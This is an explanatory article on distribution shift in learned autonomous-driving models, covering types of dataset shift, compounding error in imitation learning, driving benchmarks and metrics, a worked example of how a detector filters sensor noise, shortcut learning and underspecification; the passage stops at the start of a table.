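# Distribution shift in learned driving models: why they filter sensor noise but falter in a new country or new weather

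## What a driving model learns and how its conditions can change

A driving model is a learned component of an automated vehicle. It takes data from cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or other parts of the car's software, and outputs something the car needs to drive, such as the positions of nearby pedestrians or a path for the next four seconds. Engineers fit the model to recordings of real driving instead of writing its rules by hand. The recordings come from particular cities, seasons, cars and drivers, and the mix of conditions in them is the model's training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the conditions in which the model is used.

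Distribution shift is routine because no company can record driving everywhere. In their paper on *Shifts*, a public dataset that includes driving scenes from the Russian company Yandex, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) observe that most developers keep their cars in a few places because operating in a new one is expensive. A model trained in those places usually copes with random sensor error but often does worse in a new city or in snow, and the same learning process can produce both results.

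### Four kinds of model

An object detector takes an image or a cloud of lidar points and draws a box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist, with a label and a confidence for each box. A motion predictor takes the recent movements of those road users, usually with a detailed map, and forecasts where each will go; in the Yandex data it gets five seconds of a scene and has to forecast the next five. A planner uses this information to choose the car's own path. An end-to-end policy replaces the whole chain with a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path, or into steering and braking. (In robotics a policy is any rule that turns observations into actions.)

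End-to-end policies are especially vulnerable to a change of place, according to *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026). A modular system has separate networks for separate jobs, while an end-to-end policy passes everything through one shared block, the backbone, which compresses the images into a numerical description of the scene. If that description is tied to the peculiarities of one city, the path planned from it will be too.

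Fitting works in much the same way for all four. The training data are N pairs, each with an observation oᵢ, say the camera images at one moment, and a target yᵢ, the answer the model should have given. For a detector, the targets are typically boxes that people have drawn or checked. For a motion predictor the recording itself supplies the target, since it contains what the other car did next. For a planner or an end-to-end policy the target is usually the path that the human driver took, and learning from it goes by the name of imitation learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective in this form:

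minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ))

Here π is the model, θ stands for its adjustable numbers (often many millions of them), and the loss L measures the gap between the model's output and the target, for instance the distance between two paths. Training adjusts θ until the average gap over the recordings is small. A situation that fills a tenth of the recordings supplies a tenth of the terms in that average, while one that never appears supplies none. The formula therefore does not determine what the model will do in an unrecorded situation, and any success there depends on how well the model extends what it learned from other situations. Many newer systems add a second round of training, generally after this one, in which a simulator, a scoring rule or a stronger model evaluates π's own driving.

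Developers test the trained model on recordings they held back from training. This test relies on the assumption that training data, test data and the data met in use are all independent samples from a single distribution, which Malinin and colleagues say pervades machine learning. If that holds, a good test score carries over to the road. But the held-back clips usually come from the same cities, months and cars as the rest. The standard training and test portions of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, both mix Boston and Singapore, and Naeinian and colleagues say that scores on such mixed data mainly reflect "interpolation within a known distribution". Such a score is good evidence of how the model will perform on another morning in Boston, but weak evidence at best of how it will perform in Pittsburgh. Measuring that requires a zero-shot test, which tests the model in a new place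 or condition without any training on it. Data from the same mix as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a mix that differs in at least one respect are out-of-distribution.

### Three ways for conditions to change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the model's input and y is the right answer. It classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes.

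In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes, while P(y | x), the right response to a given input, stays the same. For example, the right response to an image of a snow-covered bend was always to follow the bend slowly, but the training recordings contained no such image.

Prior probability shift, also called label shift, occurs when the frequency of each class, P(y), changes but the appearance of each class does not. For example, a blurred shape might fit a cyclist twice as well as it fits a pedestrian. If the training recordings held ten pedestrians for every cyclist, the shape is still more likely to be a pedestrian, by ten to two. In a new city with equal numbers of each, it is more likely to be a cyclist, by two to one. A detector that learned the old frequencies will wrongly favor "pedestrian" there.

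Concept shift occurs when the correct action y for the same input x changes, so P(y | x) differs. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after a full stop, but in New York City this is illegal unless a sign allows it. Cameras in the two places can record identical images of an empty junction with a red light, even though the correct action differs. Adding the car's location to the model's input helps because the two cases then no longer have the same x, whereas better vision does not help.

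Real changes in driving conditions tend to combine these shifts. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) treats varying weather as mainly covariate shift, a switch between datasets as mainly label shift, and rare "corner cases" as all three at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left aside the case where P(x) and P(y | x) change together, partly because they thought it rarer and partly because they thought it impossible to solve at the time. This case is not rare in driving. A car that crosses from France into England meets new road signs and a new side of the road on the same day.

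A cruder division is often more useful for experiments. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split a driving scene into appearance A and geometry G, with P(A, G) = P(A | G) · P(G). An appearance shift changes how the scene looks but not its geometry or the correct manoeuvre. A structural shift changes the road layout, the objects, the traffic rules or how people behave. They criticise earlier tests because the rainy test data often come from different streets as well, so nobody can tell whether the rain or the streets caused a failure. More cyclists and a new rule on red lights are structural shifts. Light snow comes close to a pure appearance shift, but deep snow hides lane markings and reduces grip, which changes the correct manoeuvre too.

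An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of places and conditions in which its makers intend it to operate, and safety claims hold only within that domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector to show that the domain need not match what the model has learned. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it even though the model may have learned from only a handful of images of that sign. The rare sign is arguably more dangerous, because the car encounters it where its makers said the car could operate.

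### Noise, a changed environment and compounding error

Sensor noise is random error in a measurement that carries no information about the scene. For example, one lidar reading may be two centimetres too long and the next one centimetre too short. Fitting an average over many examples tends to cancel these errors, as a short calculation in the next section shows. Errors caused by a changed environment do not cancel in this way. If a wet road reflects headlights in a way the recordings never contained, the misleading pattern can persist from frame to frame. Whether noise counts as a change of conditions depends on the training data. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts among the causes of covariate shift, so noise of an unfamiliar kind or size counts as such a change.

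A driving model can cause its own distribution shift through compounding error, even when the outside world stays the same. Suppose the model steers slightly wrong and the car ends up half a metre left of its usual line. Human drivers seldom wander there, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back. The model errs more, the car drifts further, and the inputs become even less like the training data.

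Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result compactly:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π\* is the expert, π is the imitator, and ε is the imitator's average chance of a mistake in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, the chance that the imitator departs from the expert's course at least once is at most T·ε. Nothing is known about its behaviour after a departure, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of up to T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

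If a driving model makes ten decisions a second and one mistake per thousand decisions, a ten-second drive has 100 steps and the bound allows 10 units of extra cost. Mistakes without after-effects would add only 0.1. Doubling the drive to twenty seconds raises the bound to 40. Because the cost can never exceed the number of steps, T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT², where ε is the error rate. With these numbers the two are equal at 1,000 steps, so for drives longer than 100 seconds the bound is just the maximum possible cost and guarantees nothing.

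Quadratic growth in error is a worst case. Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach it, but they also prove that total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, when the imitator is accurate in the situations it reaches itself and the expert could recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes. To achieve this, their method, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, and trains it again on the enlarged data.

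Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can achieve linear growth too, if training uses the logarithmic loss, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent the expert. In their test with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such proofs need the learner to match the expert more exactly than is possible when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. In that setting they construct problems where the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the controlled system damps disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate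 actions by a random process called diffusion, did better in their simulations, and sufficiently varied expert data also limits the growth. The T² bound therefore does not predict how any actual car's error will grow, but a low error on recorded frames still does not by itself guarantee a low error on the road. Since ε multiplies the whole term, a new city that triples the error per step also triples the bound.

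### Tests and measures

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, and the output does not affect what comes next. The test is easy to run and repeat, but it cannot reveal compounding error because the model always starts from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions determine what it encounters next. Such a test can run on a real road, which is slow and risky, or in a simulator such as CARLA, which offers tests in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

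Average precision is the usual measure for detectors. To compute it, one ranks all the detector's boxes by confidence and moves down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. A match commonly requires a minimum overlap between the predicted and labeled boxes, but the criterion varies, so scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

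Displacement error is the distance between a predicted path and the recorded one. Researchers report its average over the forecast (ADE, or L2 error) or its value at the end (FDE), in metres. A motion predictor may output several paths, and the "minimum" versions of these measures score only the best one. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something.

Displacement error does not reliably predict how well a planner drives. About three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes involve simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), and a network that received the car's own motion but no camera images matched the best displacement errors there. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven planners with both open-loop and closed-loop results. The planner with the smallest displacement error had the second-worst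 closed-loop driving score. Across all seven, the rank correlation between error and score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With so few planners, that correlation is indistinguishable from chance.

The NAVSIM benchmark was a response to this problem. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

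PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision (½ if it hit a static object), and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, so either failure can reduce the scene's score to 0. EP measures progress along the route, TTC drops to 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. A plan with no violations and 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92 on the usual 100-point scale. The benchmark leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. On the remaining test set, navtest, holding speed and heading scores 22 and human drivers score 95.

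PDMS tracks closed-loop results much better than displacement error does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and closed-loop results, though with only eight planners. One very cautious planner ranked third on PDMS but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score. Naeinian and colleagues call their NAVSIM results closed-loop, but PDMS doesn't test how a planner responds to the effects of its own plan, so those results are better read as open-loop evidence with a more sensible score than displacement error.

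Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, moved evaluation closer to closed-loop testing. Their Extended PDM Score (EPDMS) adds driving direction and traffic lights to the conditions that can zero a score, and lane keeping and stricter comfort terms to the average. It also waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. The full test has two stages. After the first plan, the planner must plan again from artificial camera views up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The views nearest the endpoint of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, so a planner that cannot recover from a small drift scores much lower. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage.

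PDMS and EPDMS scores can't be compared directly. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports that one planner scored 95.5 PDMS on navtest, level with the human drivers, and 59.4 EPDMS on navhard, the harder two-stage test. Yang and colleagues find that NAVSIM scores are now so close that small differences between planners mean little, and they recommend testing on harder distributions instead.

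## How a model filters sensor noise, and what the filter assumes

Suppose that the loss in the training formula is squared error, the square of the gap between output and answer. The output with the smallest expected loss for a given input is then the average of the answers that accompanied that input in training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derives this by splitting the error in two:

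E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[(y − m(x))²]

Here x is the input, f(x) is the model's output, y is the answer, m(x) is the average answer for that input, and E[·] is the average over the training distribution. Training can change only the first part, which is zero when f(x) equals m(x). The second part is the scatter of the answers around their average, which no model can remove. The result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to reproduce m(x).

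### A partly hidden car

An example with invented numbers shows how this average filters noise. A detector has to estimate the length of a car partly hidden by another vehicle. In the training city, cars average 4.0 m in length with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The partial view gives a length reading with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.6 m. Lengths and errors both follow a bell curve.

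Consider all the training cars whose reading came out at 5.0 m. Very few of them are really that long, because a 5 m car is more than three standard deviations above the average. Most are cars of a little over 4 m that happened to get a large reading error. Their average true length is 4.2 m, so 4.2 m is the output with the smallest loss. The same reasoning for every possible reading gives a straight line:

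estimate = 4.0 + w · (reading − 4.0), where w = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

The weight w is the share of the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between cars. Here that share is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from 4.0 m towards the reading. The detector learns both the 4.0 and the 0.2 by fitting the examples. Statisticians would call the 4.0 m average and the spread around it the detector's prior, meaning what it assumes about cars before it gets a reading.

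The error of this estimate also has two parts:

estimate − true length = 0.8 · (4.0 − true length) + 0.2 · (reading error)

The reading error shrinks from 0.6 m to 0.12 m, but the detector also discounts most of the real differences between cars, which adds an error of 0.24 m. The combined typical error (the root mean square) is √(0.12² + 0.24²), or 0.27 m, less than half that of the raw reading. Most of this accuracy comes from the prior, since a detector that ignored its sensor and always answered 4.0 m would have a typical error of 0.30 m.

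If the detector moves to a place where cars average 5.0 m, with the same spread and the same sensor, the first part of the error averages 0.8 × (4.0 − 5.0), so the estimates are 0.8 m short on average. The typical error is √(0.8² + 0.27²), or 0.84 m, worse than the raw reading's 0.6 m. Averaging the estimates over ten frames of the same car would shrink the noise part but not the 0.8 m shortfall.

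Replacing the 4.0 in the rule with 5.0 brings the typical error back to 0.27 m, without changing the sensor or how the detector reads it. Adding the full 1.0 m difference to every output instead would overshoot by 0.2 m, because the old rule had already moved a fifth of the way towards the longer readings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found this over-correction in real detectors in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, where car size was a main obstacle to moving detectors between countries.

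The filter stays more accurate than the raw reading until the average length has moved by √(0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.67 m, which is the standard deviation of the readings in training. A difference of 0.3 m between two cities would raise the typical error only from 0.27 m to 0.36 m.

### Noise in the recorded answers

The answers in the training data contain errors too. People who draw boxes misplace them by a few centimetres, and human drivers wander within their lane. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noise2Noise* that such errors are harmless under squared error if they average to zero, because the average answer for each input stays the same. They tested this on photographs with artificial noise. One network was trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, while another never saw a clean picture and was trained to turn each noisy picture into a second noisy version of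 the same scene. Across three test collections, the first scored 31.63 decibels and the second 31.61 on a measure of closeness to the clean original, where higher is better.

The second network could not succeed at its task, because one picture gives no information about the random noise in another. Its training loss therefore did not fall, but its output still became cleaner. With a finite dataset, some noise remains in the output, and its variance is the average variance of the errors in the training targets divided by the number of training samples. A detector trained on noisy labels therefore needs more data, but the noise does not bias it.

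The guarantee fails when the errors don't average to zero. When Lehtinen and colleagues covered photographs with random text, training with squared error shifted the result towards the text's average colour, grey. Absolute error (the size of the gap, unsquared) worked because it is minimised by the median, and most pixels still had their true colour. When random colours replaced more than half of the pixels, the median failed too, and they needed a loss that is minimised by the most common value. Averaging can also fail when every recorded answer is correct. If half of the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average path runs into it.

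### Noise added on purpose

Engineers often add random noise to the inputs during training to make a model steadier. Bishop worked out what this does. Let the added noise have an average of zero, a small variance η², and no correlation between one input and another. A small disturbance changes the output by roughly the disturbance times the slope of the output with respect to that input. After squaring and averaging, the terms in which the noise appears once cancel out, and the terms in which it appears squared remain:

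error with noisy inputs ≈ error with clean inputs + η² · E[Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

The extra term penalises functions whose output changes a lot when any input xᵢ changes slightly, so training with noise favours a flatter function. The full expansion also contains second derivatives, but Bishop showed that, to this order of approximation, they vanish at the function that minimises the total.

The hidden car gives the same result by a different route. Suppose the recordings contain perfect length readings, and an engineer adds noise of 0.6 m to them during training. Without the noise, the best rule is to copy the reading, a slope of 1. With it, a line of slope b through the average car has the error

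(1 − b)² · 0.3² + b² · 0.6²

The second term is the sensitivity penalty, and the total is smallest at b = 0.2, which is the same filter as before. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that for linear models, adding noise is equivalent to penalizing squared slopes, however large the noise is.

The penalty pulls the slope towards zero, and a rule with a slope near zero predicts close to the training average. In this example, adding noise as a general protection against unfamiliar conditions therefore makes the detector steadier against jitter but more dependent on the cars of the training city. This side effect is smaller when many inputs carry the same information, because the penalty then mainly spreads the model's reliance across them. Bishop's conditions also exclude much of what happens to real sensors. Dirt on a lens or glare from a low sun affects thousands of neighbouring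 pixels together, and training with independent noise on each pixel does little to prepare a model for that.

### The argument and its premises

The case for trusting a learned filter can be set out in steps:

1. The noise in use is like the noise in training.
2. The noise is unrelated to the answer.
3. The mix of scenes is the same in use as in training.
4. The training data cover the inputs that the model meets in use.
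5. Therefore the average answer learned in training is also the best estimate in use.

Each premise can fail without the others, and the hidden car shows how much each failure costs.

If the noise changes, the weight of 0.2 is wrong. Doubling the reading error to 1.2 m raises the typical error from 0.27 m to 0.34 m, slightly worse than the 0.29 m that a detector retrained for the new noise would manage. A much better sensor, with an error of 0.1 m, lowers the old detector's typical error only to 0.24 m. That is worse than the raw reading, because the rule still gives the reading a weight of only 0.2.

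Noise related to the answer is harder to notice. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) states that learning from noisy answers requires the noise in the input and the noise in the answer to be independent. Human labellers can break this condition by drawing their boxes around the same lidar points that the detector receives. If half of each reading's error ends up in the label, the best fit to those labels gives the reading a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The detector then reproduces part of the noise, and its typical error against the true lengths rises to 0.38 m. A test on held-back recordings labelled by the same people would instead show an improvement, with an error of only 0.13 m.

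The longer cars are an example of a changed mix of scenes, and the typical error there is 0.84 m. This is a label shift, as defined in the previous section, because the lengths change but the way a given length produces a reading does not. About 7% of readings in the training city are 5.0 m or longer, so a single reading of that size looks ordinary, and only the average over many cars would reveal the change.

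When an input falls outside the training data, the formula for the average has no examples to use. Suppose a 12 m bus appears in a city whose recordings contained only cars. The straight line would put its length at 5.6 m, which is badly wrong but predictable. A neural network need not follow a straight line outside its data, and the training loss does not limit its output for the bus.

A constant offset in the sensor, which breaks the first premise, adds w times its size to the error. A shift in the average car, which breaks the third, adds 1 − w times its size. With w at 0.2, a sensor that reads half a metre short adds 0.1 m of error, while cars that are half a metre longer add 0.4 m. This difference helps to explain why one detector can tolerate a poor sensor and fail abroad. A detector with w near 1 would handle the longer cars better than the poor sensor. Experiments are needed to show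 how far real networks, with millions of inputs and less tidy noise, follow this pattern.

### Richer data and sharper sensors

The example may overstate the problem, because it gives the detector a poor sensor and a narrow range of training cars, and a modern system has neither. With a reading error of 0.1 m in both training and use, w rises to 0.9, and the typical error after the move to 5 m cars falls from 0.84 m to 0.14 m. That is still slightly worse than the raw reading, but the extra 4 cm would matter to few planners.

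Training on equal numbers of cars from both cities, with the original sensor, makes the average length 4.5 m and widens the spread. The best straight-line rule then has a weight of 0.49 and a typical error of 0.42 m in either city. This halves the error in the city of long cars but raises it by more than half in the original one. If the input also identifies the city, the detector can learn a separate average for each and reach a typical error of 0.27 m in both. This works only for cities in the training data.

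The objection is weakest when a better sensor can't supply the missing information. Wang and colleagues observe that only one side of a car is visible at a time, so a detector has to estimate the rest of the box from experience. A better lidar measures the visible side more precisely but can't measure the hidden end, and it can't show what a pedestrian behind a van is about to do. Here the reading carries little information, w stays small, and the model's estimate depends mainly on what was typical in training.

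More data of the same kind may not improve a driving model. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained an end-to-end policy on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving in one town of CARLA. The policy trained on 10 hours did best in most of their tests, especially in dense traffic and in new conditions. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the extra hours added mostly ordinary driving, which then dominated the average loss. The result may not hold for 100 hours of driving collected across ten towns.

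### Shortcuts

So far the detector has used the right evidence, the visible part of the car, but combined it with an outdated average. A model can also rely on the wrong evidence. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with this layout almost perfectly, but its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it has learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, so the network couldn't learn from the data which of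 these the researchers intended it to use.

They describe a medical case similar to the hidden car. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there. This statistical information was useful within the original hospitals, just as the 4.0 m average was useful for the hidden car.

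Lidar detectors have a shortcut much like the corners. Most receive each point as coordinates measured from the sensor, and in *GBlobs*, Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes detectors rely more on an object's position than on its shape. They replaced the coordinates with a description of each small cluster of points, giving its centre relative to its surroundings and its spread in each direction. This description is the same wherever the cluster sits. A detector trained this way on Waymo's American recordings and tested on the German KITTI dataset beat the best earlier method by more than 21 points of mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes), with no loss on Waymo data. Because only the input changed, the gain is good evidence that reliance on position was part of the problem.

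Position is still informative. In a follow-up report on detectors for cars with differently mounted sensors, the same group found that the shape-based detector was better up to about 28 m but much worse beyond that, where a cluster may hold a single point and have no measurable shape. They used the coordinate-based detector past 30 m. This fits how the filter works, since a prior helps most where the measurement is weakest. But they measured the crossover on sensor mountings that also appeared in training, so the far-range advantage of coordinates may not hold for a new mounting.

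End-to-end policies can learn more shortcuts because the recordings contain everything that happened to accompany the driver's actions. Codevilla and colleagues describe an "inertia problem", in which the policy learns that low speed means no acceleration because a stationary car in the recordings is nearly always still stationary a moment later. In their simulator, the policy sometimes stopped at a light and never started again, and the share of drives that failed this way grew with the amount of training data. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

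Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, looked for such dependence in SparseDrive, a planner already trained on nuScenes. They removed detected road users one at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. They then compared the results with a hand-written rule that used geometry, speed and object type to judge whether each road user could affect the car. On average, removing a relevant road user moved the plan 9.5 times as far as removing an irrelevant one. In individual frames, however, removing the most influential irrelevant road user moved it as far as removing a real hazard. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the usual open-loop errors by less than 0.1 m, so those errors barely reflect the problem. The rule may also misjudge relevance, since a parked car off the route may sometimes be a fair reason for caution.

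A planner can score well on the NAVSIM benchmark without seeing the current traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a camera-based planner's view of the current scene with stored scene information from earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. The planner's only other inputs were its own speed, acceleration and route command. On the first version of NAVSIM it scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information. It drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, which was mostly enough over four seconds. The loss was much larger on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two benchmarks with full closed-loop driving. These results don't show that planners with working cameras ignore traffic.

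### Equal in testing, different in use

Several rules can fit the same training data, as with the stars and moons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-back data. Arbitrary details, such as the network's random starting values, then determine which model training produces, and these models may behave very differently under new conditions.

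Suppose the hidden-car detector also uses the car's height, and that height and visible length always imply the same answer in the training city. A rule that puts weight c on length and 1 − c on height then gives the same estimates there for every c between 0 and 1. In a place where cars are a metre longer but no taller, the estimate from height is a metre too short, so the rule's error is 1 − c metres. Two training runs might therefore produce detectors with the same test score, one of which is right in the new place while the other is a metre off.

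D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the examples. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated images. Copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on a far bigger image collection averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. On images with reduced contrast, the larger classifier averaged 46% against the smaller one's 9%, but its copies varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8.

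An experiment on medical images in the same paper is closer to a change of sensor. Ten copies of a network that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina agreed well on images from the four camera types in their training data but diverged on images from a fifth. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, so the size of the divergence is uncertain, but it was larger than sampling error would readily explain.

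Codevilla and colleagues trained the same driving policy twelve times with different random seeds and found that its success rate in dense simulated traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Two copies tested in a new town and new weather failed in different ways. One braked too little and hit other vehicles, while the other kept stopping for no reason and ran out of time.

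Recent planners look much steadier. Three training runs of the planner in *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM. But all three were tested on the same kind of data, and underspecified models also agree on such tests, so the result is not evidence against underspecification. Comparing runs under changed conditions is more informative because it separates two kinds of failure. Every well-trained copy of the hidden-car detector makes the 0.8 m error, so training with a new seed will not remove it. If an error varies from copy to copy, the training data did not determine what the model should do in that case.

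*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares two planners, including DiffusionDrive, each trained with three seeds on NAVSIM's usual data and three on a version that keeps training and test locations apart. At places where the usual data included an earlier drive, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher when trained on the usual data. The advantage stayed between 6.4 and 7.3 points for every pairing of seeds, so all copies share this failure. At places without an earlier drive, the advantage averaged 0.7 points and ranged from −0.4 to 2.2 depending on the seeds. Löwens and colleagues ran their own test with separated locations and concluded that planners do not overfit to places, so the two papers disagree about how much of a NAVSIM score comes from having driven the same street before.

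## Whether tolerance of noise carries over to new conditions

The hidden-car detector learned the right weight for one kind of noise at one strength. A real network has millions of inputs and might learn something more general, such as how to recognise objects through any disturbance. In that case, good results on noisy data would be evidence that a model can also cope with fog or a foreign city. The first clear test of this idea used image classifiers.

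### Training on one distortion at a time

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and networks sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. The researchers degraded the pictures in twelve ways, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise, and people outperformed three well-known networks on nearly all of these. They then trained new networks from scratch, each on a single type of distortion. Each one beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, it did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary pictures in a few cases and worse in some.

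The sharpest failure involved two kinds of random noise that look alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (about 6%) on the other. Training on more distortions did not help much. Two further networks each trained on every distortion in the set except one of these two noises. They did well on all the distortions they had trained on, but got only 11 to 14% right on the noise they had missed, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

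One likely reason is that salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise need different filters. When salt-and-pepper noise hits a minority of pixels, the rest are exact, so a good filter discards pure black and white pixels and uses the others. Uniform noise leaves no pixel exact, so the filter has to average over neighbours. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast. But neither change alone accounts for the failure of the network trained on every distortion except uniform noise, because its training included grey pictures and low-contrast pictures.

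### What larger training sets changed

Those networks learned from a fraction of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many current vision models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression that make up ImageNet-C, the usual test of robustness to corruption. ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web pictures, and a high score on it may only show that their training data included similar corruptions.

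Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web. One replaces each tile of a picture with a different small picture of similar colour. They compared 58 models on these distortions with 19 people tested in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people, so the 2018 result no longer describes the strongest models. However, large training sets do not guarantee this. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, accuracy on the new distortions had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common tests.

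Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. A vision foundation model is a large general-purpose network that turns each image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. The researchers applied nine kinds of ordinary edit, including compression and changes in brightness and contrast, to the inputs of six such models from OpenAI and Meta. They judged the models generally non-robust, and the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them. This is compatible with the more encouraging result, because an image's list of numbers can change a lot without changing which of 16 categories fits the image best. A driving model that needs exact distances can tolerate less of this change.

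Robustness also depends on the type of change. *CNS-Bench* (2025) increases the strength of a change step by step and records the strength at which each classifier first fails. Failures accumulate gradually under simulated snow, while most failures under a cartoon style occur at about the same strength. Larger models do better, though partly because they are more accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Do simulated corruptions predict real ones?

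Most robustness tests use computer-generated corruptions because real bad weather is expensive to record. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examined whether such tests predict how classifiers handle natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so it measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under a shift exceeds the level predicted from its ordinary accuracy. Some artificial shifts predicted natural robustness better than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural shifts. For example, resistance to tiny worst-case changes in pixel values correlated with stability under natural changes like those between neighbouring video frames, but hardly with accuracy on new datasets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution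 Shifts* (2021) found that a careful choice of corruptions predicts natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks do.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied this question for driving scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks that label every pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same clear-weather dataset. Each network was tested on 15 artificial corruptions and on real images of night, rain, snow and fog. Across networks, the average score on the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with the score on the real images. They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models.

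The separate conditions are less reassuring:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
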